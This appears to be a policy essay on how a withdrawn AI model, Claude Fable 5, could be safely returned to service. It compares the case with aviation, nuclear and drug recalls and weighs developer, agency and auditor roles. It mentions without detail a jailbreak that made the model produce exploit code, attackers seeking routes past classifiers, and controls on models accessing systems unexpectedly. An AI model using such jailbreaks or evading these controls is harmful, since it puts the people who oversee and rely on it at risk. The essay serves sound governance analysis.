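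Anthropic accepted a large loss of usefulness in biology when it launched Fable 5 with nearly all biology queries blocked. It wrote that the alternative was to hold the whole model back for weeks or months. Since the August update, the model has been able to help more people interpret laboratory results and understand symptoms. It still passes questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, and Anthropic concedes that this makes it unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

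Anthropic published only the favourable half of the trade-off for each change to its classifiers. It did not say how many more false alarms the July cyber classifier would raise, or how many more harmful requests, if any, the August biology classifier would miss. Readers need both halves to judge whether a safeguard is too loose or too strict.

### What the EU's code asks developers to define

The safety and security chapter of the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires each developer that signs it to write a framework describing and justifying its criteria for accepting systemic risk. The framework must sort risks into tiers and outline the safeguards for each tier. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), the code's Measure 4.1 calls for clear, measurable thresholds for every systemic risk the developer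 identifies, with an explanation of how the thresholds guide its decisions.

Under the code's text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, developers also commit to using these criteria to decide whether to proceed with a model's development, sale or use. If the risk is unacceptable, they must add safeguards and assess it again. A developer could treat a withdrawn model the same way, repairing it, reassessing the risk and restoring the model only if the risk now meets the criteria. The code's provisions would fit such a return procedure, though it does not describe them as one. Its listed reasons for a developer to reassess its framework include safeguards becoming materially less effective.

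CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers may set their own acceptable level of risk but must do so in advance, so that they cannot adjust it just before a release. If Anthropic had fixed a limit beforehand, outsiders could have asked in June whether the repaired Fable 5 met it. But a developer may update its framework as long as it records what changed and why, so a limit fixed in advance can still change before the next decision. The code guarantees the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework, so regulators may see limits that the public cannot.

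CSET also says that the tiers must be based on what models can do. A developer can use such tiers to determine when it needs strong safeguards, but not how well those safeguards must work. Fable 5's repair would not have changed its tier, because the underlying model stayed the same. A METR template defines an unacceptable tier as one where the risk would be unacceptable without adequate safeguards. It gives a verbal example about a model that can carry out cyberattacks autonomously, but the developer still has to decide what "adequate" means.

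The code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act, so the European Commission could reject a limit that it found too lenient. The Commission has not said what its own limit would be.

### Is there a published number?

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, from September 2026, finds that the thresholds developers have published since the 2024 AI summit in Seoul are largely qualitative or based on capabilities. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* likewise reports no widely agreed criteria for when a risk becomes intolerable. According to the same paper, California's SB 53 requires developers to specify measurable thresholds for catastrophic risk but, like the EU, lets developers choose them. A company or agency could still have a numerical limit in an unpublished framework or a classified document.

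Some published figures can be mistaken for limits on acceptable risk. OpenAI's definition of severe harm specifies how large an event must be, but not how probable such an event may be before OpenAI would keep a model offline. Clymer and colleagues' method begins by converting verbal risk levels into numbers, which no developer has publicly done.

Developers may have understandable reasons for not publishing an acceptable number of expected deaths. The figure would probably be used against them in court, and because the estimates above are so uncertain, an exact limit could suggest more knowledge than anyone has. A range would reflect this uncertainty more honestly, and officials could still use it to refuse a model whose risk was above the range even on optimistic assumptions.

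The industry's most recent proposal for common limits concerns capability. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that on 30 November OpenAI suggested limiting how far AI may surpass human abilities until developers can show that their safeguards are sufficient. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI proposed perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text, as one of the common benchmarks. This benchmark could not settle a case like Fable 5's, because adding a classifier to a model does not change its perplexity.

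## What do aviation, nuclear power and medicine require before a return to service?

American regulators of aircraft, reactors and medicines decide whether a withdrawn product may return. Before readmitting the Boeing 737 MAX airliner and the Davis-Besse nuclear reactor, they published the faults that each company had to correct. The drug regulator consulted an outside committee before readmitting the multiple sclerosis drug natalizumab, and attached conditions to its return. The regulators based none of these decisions on whether the product's overall risk was below a set figure, although nuclear regulators have published such a figure for reactors in general.

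| Step | Boeing 737 MAX | Davis-Besse reactor | Natalizumab (Tysabri) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who suspended it | The aviation regulator, by emergency order | The operator shut it down, and the nuclear regulator then restricted its restart | The manufacturers withdrew it, and the drug regulator halted trials |
| Who investigated | Accident investigators, the regulator, Boeing and several outside panels | The regulator's inspectors and the operator | The manufacturer and the regulator |
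| Conditions | Seven safety issues to correct, plus pilot training | A restart checklist | A warning label, limits on who may take it, and registration |
| Who verified | The regulator, with a technical advisory board | A panel of the regulator's staff | The regulator's staff, with an advisory committee |
| Who readmitted it | The head of the regulator | The regulator's regional head | The regulator |
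| Time out of service | 20 months | About two years | 15 months |
| What followed | Checks on airlines and on each new aircraft | Yearly assessments and extra oversight | Registered prescribers, and treatment stopped at the first symptom |

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down when the aircraft was flying at too steep an angle to the oncoming air. MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure that angle. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, the sensor gave false readings and MCAS forced the nose down repeatedly. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

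After the first crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to give pilots a revised emergency procedure but did not ground the aircraft. In December 2018 its staff estimated that, without a repair to MCAS, the fleet would suffer more than 15 fatal crashes over 30 years, according to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The FAA expected Boeing to have a repair ready by July 2019 and let the aircraft keep flying.

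That estimate assumed that 99 out of 100 pilots would respond correctly if MCAS misfired. One of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, rather than the four seconds expected under FAA guidance, and the committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA. The estimate implied only a 1 or 2% chance of a crash in the next five months, if the risk was spread evenly over the planned fleet of 4,800 aircraft. A crash did happen within those five months. This could have been bad luck, but it is more likely that the estimate was too low. An AI regulator who calculated expected harm could make the same mistake by relying on one untested guess about how people behave.

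The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, after flight data and wreckage suggested that two crashes had a common cause. The law that allows such emergency orders also requires the FAA to immediately begin a proceeding about the emergency. The Commerce Department had no comparable duty after it sent its letter about Claude Fable 5.

FAA (2020) lists seven safety issues and explains what each correction had to achieve. For example, a false reading from one sensor must not set off MCAS. Boeing met this condition by making the software compare readings from two sensors and disregard both if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. Safe flight also must not depend on how quickly the pilots carry out an emergency procedure. Because the FAA specified results, Boeing could choose its own design and others could still check whether it worked.

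The review also found faults that had played no part in the crashes. An extremely rare failure in the flight computer could move the tail in a similar way, and some wiring broke the FAA's rules on separation. A review confined to the known flaw would probably have missed both. After testing an early version of the repaired software, the FAA's evaluators provisionally decided that pilots needed no extra simulator sessions. Boeing then had to modify the software several more times, and in September 2020 the evaluators, working with regulators from Brazil, Canada and the European Union, concluded that pilots did need simulator training.

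More than 40 FAA staff worked full time on the review, for a total of over 60,000 hours. A technical advisory board of experts from the Air Force, NASA, a federal transport research centre and the FAA itself separately examined Boeing's changes. None of these experts had worked on the aircraft's original certification, so the board was independent of that decision, though not entirely independent of the FAA. The board set 11 tasks to be completed before the aircraft returned to service.

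The FAA also explained why it rejected a suggestion it had considered in response to the board's opinion, which was to let pilots silence a false stall warning by pulling a circuit breaker. In simulator tests, the pilots could not reach the breaker with their harnesses properly fastened, and one had to leave his seat. The FAA concluded that the procedure would create more danger than it removed, and anyone who disagrees can examine the test and the reasoning.

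Steve Dickson, the FAA's administrator, lifted the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX on 18 November 2020. He had flown the aircraft for two hours in September, which was a public show of confidence but little evidence about rare failures. According to the FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2020), the decision applied at once to newly certified aircraft built to the corrected design. Airlines had to modify each aircraft in the existing American fleet, test its sensors and train its pilots before flying it again. Other countries made their own decisions about aircraft on their registers.

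According to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020), the agency would inspect each newly built 737 MAX in person. The FAA's *N 8900.570*, a notice to its own staff, also required inspectors to evaluate and record each airline's process for returning the aircraft to service.

### Certification work delegated to Boeing

The FAA authorises some employees of manufacturers to do certification work on its behalf, a practice it defends partly on the grounds that the manufacturer knows the product best. The Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (OIG), found that Boeing's arrangements did not ensure these employees were adequately independent. It also found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

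A House investigation was harsher, documenting several cases in which Boeing employees acting for the FAA did not pass on information that could have made the aircraft safer. In one, an employee raised a concern inside the company in 2016 but never told the FAA, Business Jet Traveler reported. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020) reports that the investigation also found FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing". Democratic staff wrote the House report, but the Inspector General separately reached a similar view on independence.

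Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the original certification had followed the rules. The House Transportation Committee took this as proof that the rules were inadequate, since two compliant aircraft had crashed. Its report gives an example of how a company could comply and still miss a danger. Boeing did not simulate one sensor failing and the other then giving false data, because it had judged that combination "extremely improbable", which in FAA guidance means about once in a billion flight hours. A strict numerical standard offers little protection if a company can meet it with an untested estimate.

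For the return to service, the FAA made every finding about the MCAS changes itself instead of delegating some of that work, as it otherwise would have. But staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, then under a Republican chairman, found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how fast pilots react to an MCAS failure. Those tests were meant to check the assumption about pilots that had contributed to the crashes.

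### The Davis-Besse reactor

In February 2002 FirstEnergy shut down its Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio for refuelling. Workers then found that leaking boric acid had eaten a deep cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sent inspectors and issued a confirmatory action letter, which sets out what an operator must do before the agency will approve a restart. It later placed the case in its "red" category, the most serious of four, as Nuclear Engineering International reported.

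On 29 April the NRC set up an oversight panel, which issued a restart checklist on 16 August. According to the NRC's *EA-03-214*, FirstEnergy had to resolve every issue on the list before the agency would consider approving a restart. As well as dealing with the damaged lid, FirstEnergy had to show that other safety systems would work as designed and that it had addressed the plant's management and safety-culture problems.

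The NRC drew the panel from its own staff, naming a senior official as chairman and adding inspectors, engineers and a risk analyst. The panel tracked its work in a 47-page table, the NRC's *Restart Action Matrix* (2004), which recorded each issue's source, who was responsible for it, how that person would check it, and when and on what evidence the panel closed it. For possible leaks at the bottom of the vessel, one NRC office had to approve the acceptance criteria, and an inspector then judged the results of a test at operating pressure and temperature. The panel closed the item in November 2003.

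FirstEnergy had hoped to restart in April 2003 but waited nearly another year. On 12 February 2004 its managers made their case for restarting at a public meeting. The NRC's *0350 Oversight Panel for 2004* (2004) shows that the agency had said beforehand that it would not decide that day. This gave the panel time to consider the case without the company present.

The panel recommended the restart but did not approve it. Grobe (2004), in *Recommendation for NRC to Approve Restart of the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station*, wrote to two senior officials on 26 February that staff had completed the work needed to resolve the checklist. One of them, the regional administrator James Caldwell, removed the restriction on 8 March. Under an earlier edition of the NRC's manual, headquarters advised the administrator on such decisions. The 2023 edition requires two senior headquarters officials to agree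 with the administrator's decision.

Caldwell approved the restart with an order requiring yearly independent assessments of the plant. The NRC's *Plant Status Update and Restart Approval* (2004) adds that the agency would continue its enhanced oversight. In May, the panel was still holding public meetings about the plant's performance.

The published checklist let people outside the NRC see what the agency had examined, but it gave them no right to make the agency examine anything else. NIRS (2004), a group that campaigns against nuclear power, says that it tried to raise fire-safety violations with the panel in December 2003 and that a licensing board refused it a hearing on the restart. The commission upheld the refusal in August 2004, five months after the reactor restarted.

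### Natalizumab and clinical holds

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved natalizumab (Tysabri), a multiple sclerosis drug, in November 2004. Its manufacturers, Biogen and Elan, withdrew it in February 2005 after two patients developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a rare and often fatal brain infection. Drug Topics reported that a third case emerged later and that two of the three patients died. The companies stopped sales themselves, while the FDA put further trials on hold, according to The Pharma Letter's *FDA allows reintroduction of Tysabri, after review of Biogen's TOUCH scheme* (2006).

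Biogen began a safety review to look for more cases. In February 2006 the FDA let a trial resume, and in March it asked an advisory committee whether the drug should return to the market. According to Psychiatric Times, FDA staff had written beforehand that the risk was "not well quantified", so it was unclear for which patients the benefit would justify it. Three cases are too few to establish a rate. Even if every patient had been examined, the true risk could have been anywhere from a fifth of the observed risk to nearly three times it.

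The committee's 12 members voted unanimously for the drug's return, but five opposed allowing it as a first treatment. The FDA took a position close to that of the five. On 5 June 2006, it allowed the drug back mainly for patients who had not responded to other treatments or could not tolerate them, according to the FDA's *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri)*. Patients could not combine it with other drugs that affect the immune system, because the FDA did not know how this would change the risk.

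Katz, of the FDA's neurology division, later explained that the agency and the manufacturer also designed a distribution programme, TOUCH, to make sure that patients and doctors understood the dangers. The Hospitalist reports that doctors, infusion centres and their pharmacies had to register before they could prescribe or supply the drug. Doctors had to stop treatment at the first sign of PML. The FDA reduced the residual risk by choosing who would receive the drug and by trying to catch PML early, although the drug itself was no safer than before.

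A clinical hold, which the FDA used against the trials, is an order to delay or suspend a trial. It follows different rules from a decision about a drug on sale. The FDA may issue one if participants would face "an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury". Once the company has answered all the problems the FDA raised, the agency must reply in writing within 30 days, either lifting or maintaining the hold and giving its reasons. Even if the FDA misses the deadline, the company may not restart the trial.

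"Unreasonable" is no more precise than "unacceptable risk" in the export-control regulation that Commerce Secretary Lutnick cited against Fable 5. The deadline still helps a company, because it limits how long the company must wait for an explanation of what remains wrong.

### The nuclear safety goals

The NRC has defined "safe enough" more precisely than most regulators. Under its 1986 policy statement, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident for an average person living within about a mile of a plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For people living within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes.

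About 5 in 10,000 Americans die in accidents each year and about 2 in 1,000 die of cancer. The goals therefore allow a reactor to add an annual risk of about 5 in 10 million of prompt death and 2 in a million of fatal cancer.

Nobody can confirm such small risks by counting deaths, so engineers work with two events that come earlier in an accident. They aim to keep damage to a reactor's core to no more than once in 10,000 years of operation, and a large early release of radioactivity to no more than once in 100,000. To estimate these frequencies, they list the events that could start an accident and multiply each one's frequency by the chance that each safety system then fails. If a certain pipe bursts once in 1,000 years and the emergency cooling fails one time in 100, that route leads to core damage once in 100,000 years. They then add up the frequencies of all the routes they have identified.

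The goals guide the NRC's regulation of the industry, and a plant that meets them can still breach its licence. In the Davis-Besse case, the panel recommended a restart because staff had resolved the items on the checklist, not because a calculation had come out below 0.1%.

An official could apply the NRC's formula to AI models. If a country lost $100 billion a year to cyberattacks, a limit of 0.1% would let one model add $100 million in losses a year, or about $8 million a month. The calculation of expected harm currently has no limit, and this would give it one that people could debate. But the limit would apply to each model separately, so ten models at their limits would add 1%. Someone would also have to justify 0.1% as the right share for AI models, because the NRC's choice of it for reactors doesn't justify using it elsewhere.

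### Practices that would work for AI

Officials could publish the conditions for a model's return before they decide whether to allow it. They would not need to have the conditions ready on the first day, since the NRC took about five months to issue its checklist. Italy's data-protection authority was faster and published its conditions for ChatGPT within 12 days of its order, so the 19 days of the Fable 5 withdrawal would have been enough for at least a short list.

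The FAA's way of writing conditions would suit a jailbreak. Officials could have required that the technique in the Amazon report, and close variations on it, no longer produce working exploit code. Anthropic could then have decided whether to retrain the model or its classifier. Officials must be able to add conditions, because testers may find new faults, as they did in the 737 MAX. A developer could reasonably fear that the additions would never stop. Recording the source of every condition, as the NRC does, would help show whether officials added it because of evidence or a political quarrel.

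Separate verification is also feasible for AI without repeating all of the developer's work. The FAA ran only about 50 hours of its own flight and simulator tests and analysed more than 4,000 hours of Boeing's. An AI testing agency could likewise examine a developer's complete records and run its own attacks only to test the claims that matter most. The Senate staff's finding suggests that the developer should not help run those attacks.

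A staged return is easier for a hosted AI model than for an aircraft. Airlines had to modify every 737 MAX separately, while Anthropic could change Fable 5's safeguards for all its users at once and decide which groups to readmit. Mythos 5 returned to listed organisations much as natalizumab returned to selected patients. In both cases, officials relied on knowing who would use the product.

The two cases differ in who bears the risk. A patient with multiple sclerosis can weigh the chance of PML against the progress of the disease and accept the risk. When someone misuses an AI model to attack a hospital, the patients there have not agreed to the risk. Informed consent can therefore justify much of the residual risk of a medicine but very little of the risk of AI misuse.

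Written reasons would have been the simplest thing to provide in the Fable 5 case. The FAA's account of the circuit breaker shows how useful they can be even when the answer is no. An agency explaining a decision about a jailbreak would have to leave out details that could help an attacker, but it could still publish what it required, who tested the repair and how the model performed.

### Attackers, missing statistics and rival products

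Repairing a classifier differs from correcting aircraft software after a sensor fails, because attackers will look for another way past the classifier. Aviation and nuclear regulators also face the threat of sabotage, but they generally treat it as a security matter, separate from the calculation of accident risk. The NRC's 1986 safety goals, the best-known numerical standard in the three fields, leave out sabotage because the NRC had no basis for measuring that risk. They therefore exclude the kind of risk that led to Fable 5's withdrawal.

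The FAA could approve the corrected MCAS once and then watch for unexpected faults, but a new jailbreak may invalidate a classifier's test results. Testing would therefore have to continue after the model's return, and the developer would have to be ready to restrict it again.

Engineers can estimate how often pumps and valves fail because plants have run thousands of them for decades. AI developers have few records of serious harm from which to calculate a rate. The natalizumab case is closer to their situation because the FDA also had to decide with very little data. It let the drug return on terms that would help supply the missing evidence, since registered doctors were watching for the disease.

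A developer could copy this by returning a model first to users whose activity it can monitor, but it would learn less than the FDA did. A patient who develops PML goes to a doctor, who can report the case and the drug, whereas an attacker conceals the crime and the victim may never find out that an AI model helped.

Withdrawing a product also protects people less if rival products pose the same danger. When the FAA grounded the 737 MAX, passengers flew on other aircraft that did not have its version of MCAS, so the grounding removed the danger. Withdrawing Fable 5 achieved much less if, as Anthropic claims, weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities.

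The FAA's order applied to a type of aircraft, whichever airline operated it. An AI agency could similarly issue an order that applies to every developer whose model has a particular weakness, provided that it could test all the models and had legal authority over their developers.

### Years and days

Twenty months is a tolerable time to correct an airliner that may fly for decades. A review on the FAA's timescale would have outlasted Fable 5, because Anthropic released an improved version two months after the original returned. Fable 5 was withdrawn for less time than even the 30 days the FDA has to answer a request to lift a clinical hold.

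Some of the difference comes from how long repairs take. Anthropic trained a new classifier in less than three weeks, while airlines had to reroute wires and put thousands of pilots through simulators. But the FAA spent much of its time on the 737 MAX testing successive versions of the software and finding faults nobody had been looking for. Faster repairs do not shorten that work proportionally. An agency that allowed only a few days for testing would mostly be checking the reported flaw.

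A shorter review is easier to defend for an AI model than for an aircraft, because a developer can withdraw a model again in an evening, as Anthropic did on 12 June, but nobody can withdraw an aircraft that is already failing in flight. Withdrawing a model prevents serious harm only if the developer notices the misuse in time, so an agency that cuts the review to a few days should require closer monitoring in exchange.

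## Should the developer, its safety team, an agency or an independent body decide?

The developer knows a withdrawn model best, but it loses money while the model is offline. A government agency can act for outsiders the model might harm, but officials may use their power over its return in a political quarrel. Most proposals from 2026 divide the work among several bodies. They deal mainly with training and first release, so anyone who wants a rule for returning models to service has to adapt them.

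### The developer

President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies agreed in the White House Accord of 29 September that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

The developer's main advantages are knowledge and speed. Anthropic's staff already knew how Fable 5's classifiers worked and what people had been asking the model, which probably helped them train a new classifier quickly. An outside body would have needed time to learn the system before it could judge the repair.

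Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. He says those companies then become more interested in the practice. If he is right, a reputation for handling withdrawals carefully might help a developer gain staff and customers. But this is a chief executive's account of his own company, and customers cannot tell a careful return from a hasty one without seeing the test results.

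Amodei does not think reputation is enough. In September, he warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can drive a "race to the bottom". By November he had written that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution" (quoted by thezvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with him about commercial incentives but asks whether the industry should police itself at all, given that Amodei's own company is winning the race. A developer with a withdrawn model faces more of this pressure than usual, because its customers can move to a rival while the model is offline.

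The accord's signatories would reply that other people will check the company's work. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* approves of the principle behind the accord's internal teams, external auditors and board committees, that managers should not be the only judges of their own controls. It also notes that the accord includes no penalties, names no auditors and puts no agency in charge of compliance.

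Administration officials and the companies agreed on dates at a meeting on 3 December. As well as hiring auditors, the companies are to announce by the end of the year a process for controls that keep models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. CNA reports that they also committed to having minimum standards for these controls in place by 31 January 2027. The standards could require a repaired model to pass a test, though nothing in the White House's statement suggests that they will. Even if all these checks work, a company could restore a model after an auditor reported that its repair had failed. The board committee is supposed to see that problems are fixed, but the accord does not require the company to keep the model offline until they are.

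OpenAI's position is less clear. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, call for shared safety standards at each new level of capability. Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026) reports their view that laboratories should not decide alone how far AI may surpass people. But they do not say who else would judge whether a developer's safeguards were adequate. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) notes that they do not explain the government's role or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

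Competitive losses are a good reason to have common standards. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that it paused training in September at a "real competitive cost", without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. A company that keeps a public model offline for extra tests has the same problem and loses more.

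### A safety team with a veto

A veto would let a developer's safety staff keep a withdrawn model offline even if the chief executive wanted it back. Nobody prominent in the debate appears to have campaigned for such a veto. OpenAI came closest in its September guidelines for training runs, which would let any one of several senior managers, including the head of safety, stop a run.

Safety staff work closest to the evidence. They can read the original records of an attack and try variations the same afternoon, and they know which of the company's tests are weak. They can also act on suspicions they cannot yet prove to an outsider. For instance, if a classifier's results look too good, an engineer may suspect that the test attacks were too similar to those used in training.

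The problem with letting the safety team decide is that the company hires, pays and promotes its members. The company can also reorganise the team, as OpenAI reportedly did with its Preparedness team in July. Anthropic listed its shares in November, and employees who own shares in a company lose money if a long withdrawal lowers the share price. Clymer and colleagues wanted outside testers to own no shares in the developer for this reason, but a company could hardly demand that of its whole safety staff.

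Without a veto, employees who disagree can only argue or leave. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", UA.News reports. His resignation drew attention to his concerns but gave him no power over any model.

A company could make its safety team more independent by appointing the team's head for a fixed term, letting only the board remove that person, and sending written dissents to an outside regulator. These measures would make it harder to punish the team for refusing to approve a model's return. But managers could still choose someone agreeable to lead the team, and outsiders would still have to trust a decision made inside the company.

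A veto may therefore work better for stopping a model than for deciding whether it can return. The chief executive has a commercial reason to challenge the safety team if it wrongly keeps a model offline, but nobody inside the company has a commercial reason to object if the team wrongly approves a return.

### A government agency

Amodei wants Congress to give the government power to block models. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, his November essay proposes that government agencies, or private testers they license, examine frontier models for dangers in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Regulators could then stop a release, a training run or a company's internal use of a model if the risk was unacceptable. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) adds that this power would be "subject to a defined administrative process".

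Under the other principle, an agency such as CAISI would decide which safeguards a model needs at each level of capability, and it could block a model that lacked them even if the model posed no imminent danger. The remaining principles cover risk assessments, evaluators placed inside companies, and a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help develop its successors.

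Accounts of the essay mention no deadline, appeal or test for lifting a block. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had proposed rules modelled on aviation that would let officials prevent or reverse a release. Reversing a release means withdrawing the model, so such a law would also need rules for returning the model to service.

Anthropic had earlier drafted a bill with a narrower power. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a confidential version that Politico obtained in October. *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* (Neely, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department would ask a judge to block a model that posed an imminent risk of 50 or more deaths or a billion dollars in damage. These figures define how large the harm must be, but "imminent" does not specify how probable.

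Under this test, Fable 5 might well have stayed online in June. Officials would have had to show a judge that the Amazon technique could soon cause a disaster, while Anthropic argued that weaker models found the same vulnerabilities. Neely, a governance consultant, welcomes a test that a court can enforce but warns that companies tend to set standards they can meet. The November principles would give officials more power than the draft bill did, which counts against the suspicion that Anthropic only wants rules it can easily satisfy.

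The best reason to involve an agency is that people who never used the model bear much of the risk. Elected officials can answer to them in a way that a company cannot. A government can also set rules that bind every developer, including one that would ignore a voluntary standard.

Critics fear what officials would do with the power to decide. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, compares the Fable 5 affair to a drug ban in an imaginary country without drug regulation. He writes in Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* that it is unclear whether that country's officials want a remedy for one side effect, a cure for all side effects or an apology. A company in that position cannot know what to fix and may instead offer political concessions, which do nothing for safety.

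Hendrix (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, describes the administration's sudden policy changes as evidence that the country needs a more stable regulatory system. This is probably the best reply to the fear of political leverage. The government has already used export-control law to get a model taken offline, though it is doubtful that the law applies to AI models. Refusing to pass a new law would therefore not protect developers from that pressure. A statute could protect them by requiring evidence and allowing appeals, although officials might keep using the older power unless Congress restricted it.

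David Sacks opposes any requirement for approval before release. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic* (2026) quotes him calling one such plan a "DMV for AI" in August, a reference to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He argues that aviation and drug regulators take years to approve products, that China would win the race in the meantime, and that large companies would capture the regulator. An agency that reviewed only withdrawn models would have a much smaller backlog, since few models are ever withdrawn. Sacks can consistently oppose approval before release and support intervention after someone finds a flaw, as he did with Fable 5. But somebody must then decide when the intervention ends.

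Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, calls the regulator the plan's single point of failure. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) relays his argument that Amodei discusses how to align AI but not the officials who could switch it off. A court could correct some of these officials' mistakes if they had to disclose their evidence.

Choosing who should decide is harder because the administration has not published its framework for new models. Conner asks whether the framework stops developers from sharing those models with foreign governments. If it does, a developer might lose access to testers such as Britain's AI Security Institute.

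An agency also needs enough people who can judge a repair within days or weeks. CAISI's researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards, so Hot Air overstates the problem when it argues that hardly anyone outside the frontier companies and the AI safety movement has the necessary expertise. But an agency with few testers would soon depend on the developer's own results. It could hire licensed testers, as Amodei suggests, if it kept enough skilled staff to question their work.

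Some critics think Amodei's plan is too weak. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026) quotes a post by Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, who wrote that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control". He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to do so. Under a permanent ban, a model above the limit could never return, but officials would still need a procedure for models below it.

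### An independent auditor

An auditor outside both the company and the government has no product to sell or administration to defend. Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits. But under the main proposals, independent bodies would test and report, while the developer or the government would make the decision. A licensed verifier's approval could instead be made a condition of a model's return.

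Auditors would not have to rely on what a company chooses to publish. Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei admitted in September that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (Brittney Ball, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026). He proposed embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. His example is bank supervisors, who already work this way.

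*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains how this could work. The evaluators would have access to the developer's internal systems, staff and documents. GovAI recommends that they work continuously, publish detailed reports at least quarterly and have a clear way to escalate concerns. A quarterly report would have come too late for Fable 5, so a return to service would depend on the escalation procedure.

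GovAI also wants these assessments to begin with the dangers of a company's internal AI use, such as poorly monitored agents. The evaluators would need a broader remit to assess repairs to a public model's filters, but they would already know the company better than someone hired after a withdrawal.

How much access embedded evaluators get is uncertain. Anthropic has begun working with them, but thezvi writes that companies are giving evaluators less than promised, partly to protect intellectual property. He also worries about companies gaming written risk reports, and notes that Anthropic prepared one framework for California's SB 53 and kept its own policy alongside it. An evaluator who sees only the documents prepared for outsiders could approve a repair without learning about the tests that went badly.

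Money is the other threat to independence. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) notes that safety claims about AI systems still rely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they select. An assessor who blocks a model's return might not get another contract. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than it protects people. For example, a company could use a favourable audit in court as evidence that it had been careful.

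More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that tries to deal with these conflicts. The signatories say frontier companies should not own or govern evaluators, have other significant business with them, or pay them according to their findings. They also say that evaluators should control what they publish, and that companies should use several evaluators and let them disclose disagreements with each other or with the company's staff.

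These conditions would stop a developer from paying for a favourable result, but not from choosing a more lenient evaluator next time. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit and fund evaluators. If it also assigned evaluators to cases, a strict evaluator would not have to worry about losing the client.

Auditors could also be captured through funders and personal connections they share with a developer. Hot Air, a conservative site, argues that the AI safety movement has such ties to Anthropic, so auditors from the movement would be independent in law but not in practice. Its article names no audit that these ties have distorted. The pool of experts is small, and excluding everyone with a past connection to a developer might leave too few. Disclosure and a mix of evaluators from different backgrounds would be more practical.

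The charge that Anthropic is writing rules to burden its rivals rests on firmer evidence. Hot Air quotes a critic who says sample legislation from Anthropic's lobbyists covers models trained with 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Today's frontier models use about 100 times as many, and California and New York set their thresholds at 10²⁶. A low threshold would apply to smaller developers too, although Amodei says the rules he supports apply entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies. UA.News reports that after the draft leaked, an Anthropic lobbyist promised to revise it. The article also cites the economist Alex Tabarrok, who replies that real regulatory capture happens slowly and mostly in private, while the public is debating AI rules openly. The public is able to debate Amodei's essays openly, but it saw the draft bill only because somebody leaked it.

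### Two proposals from 2023

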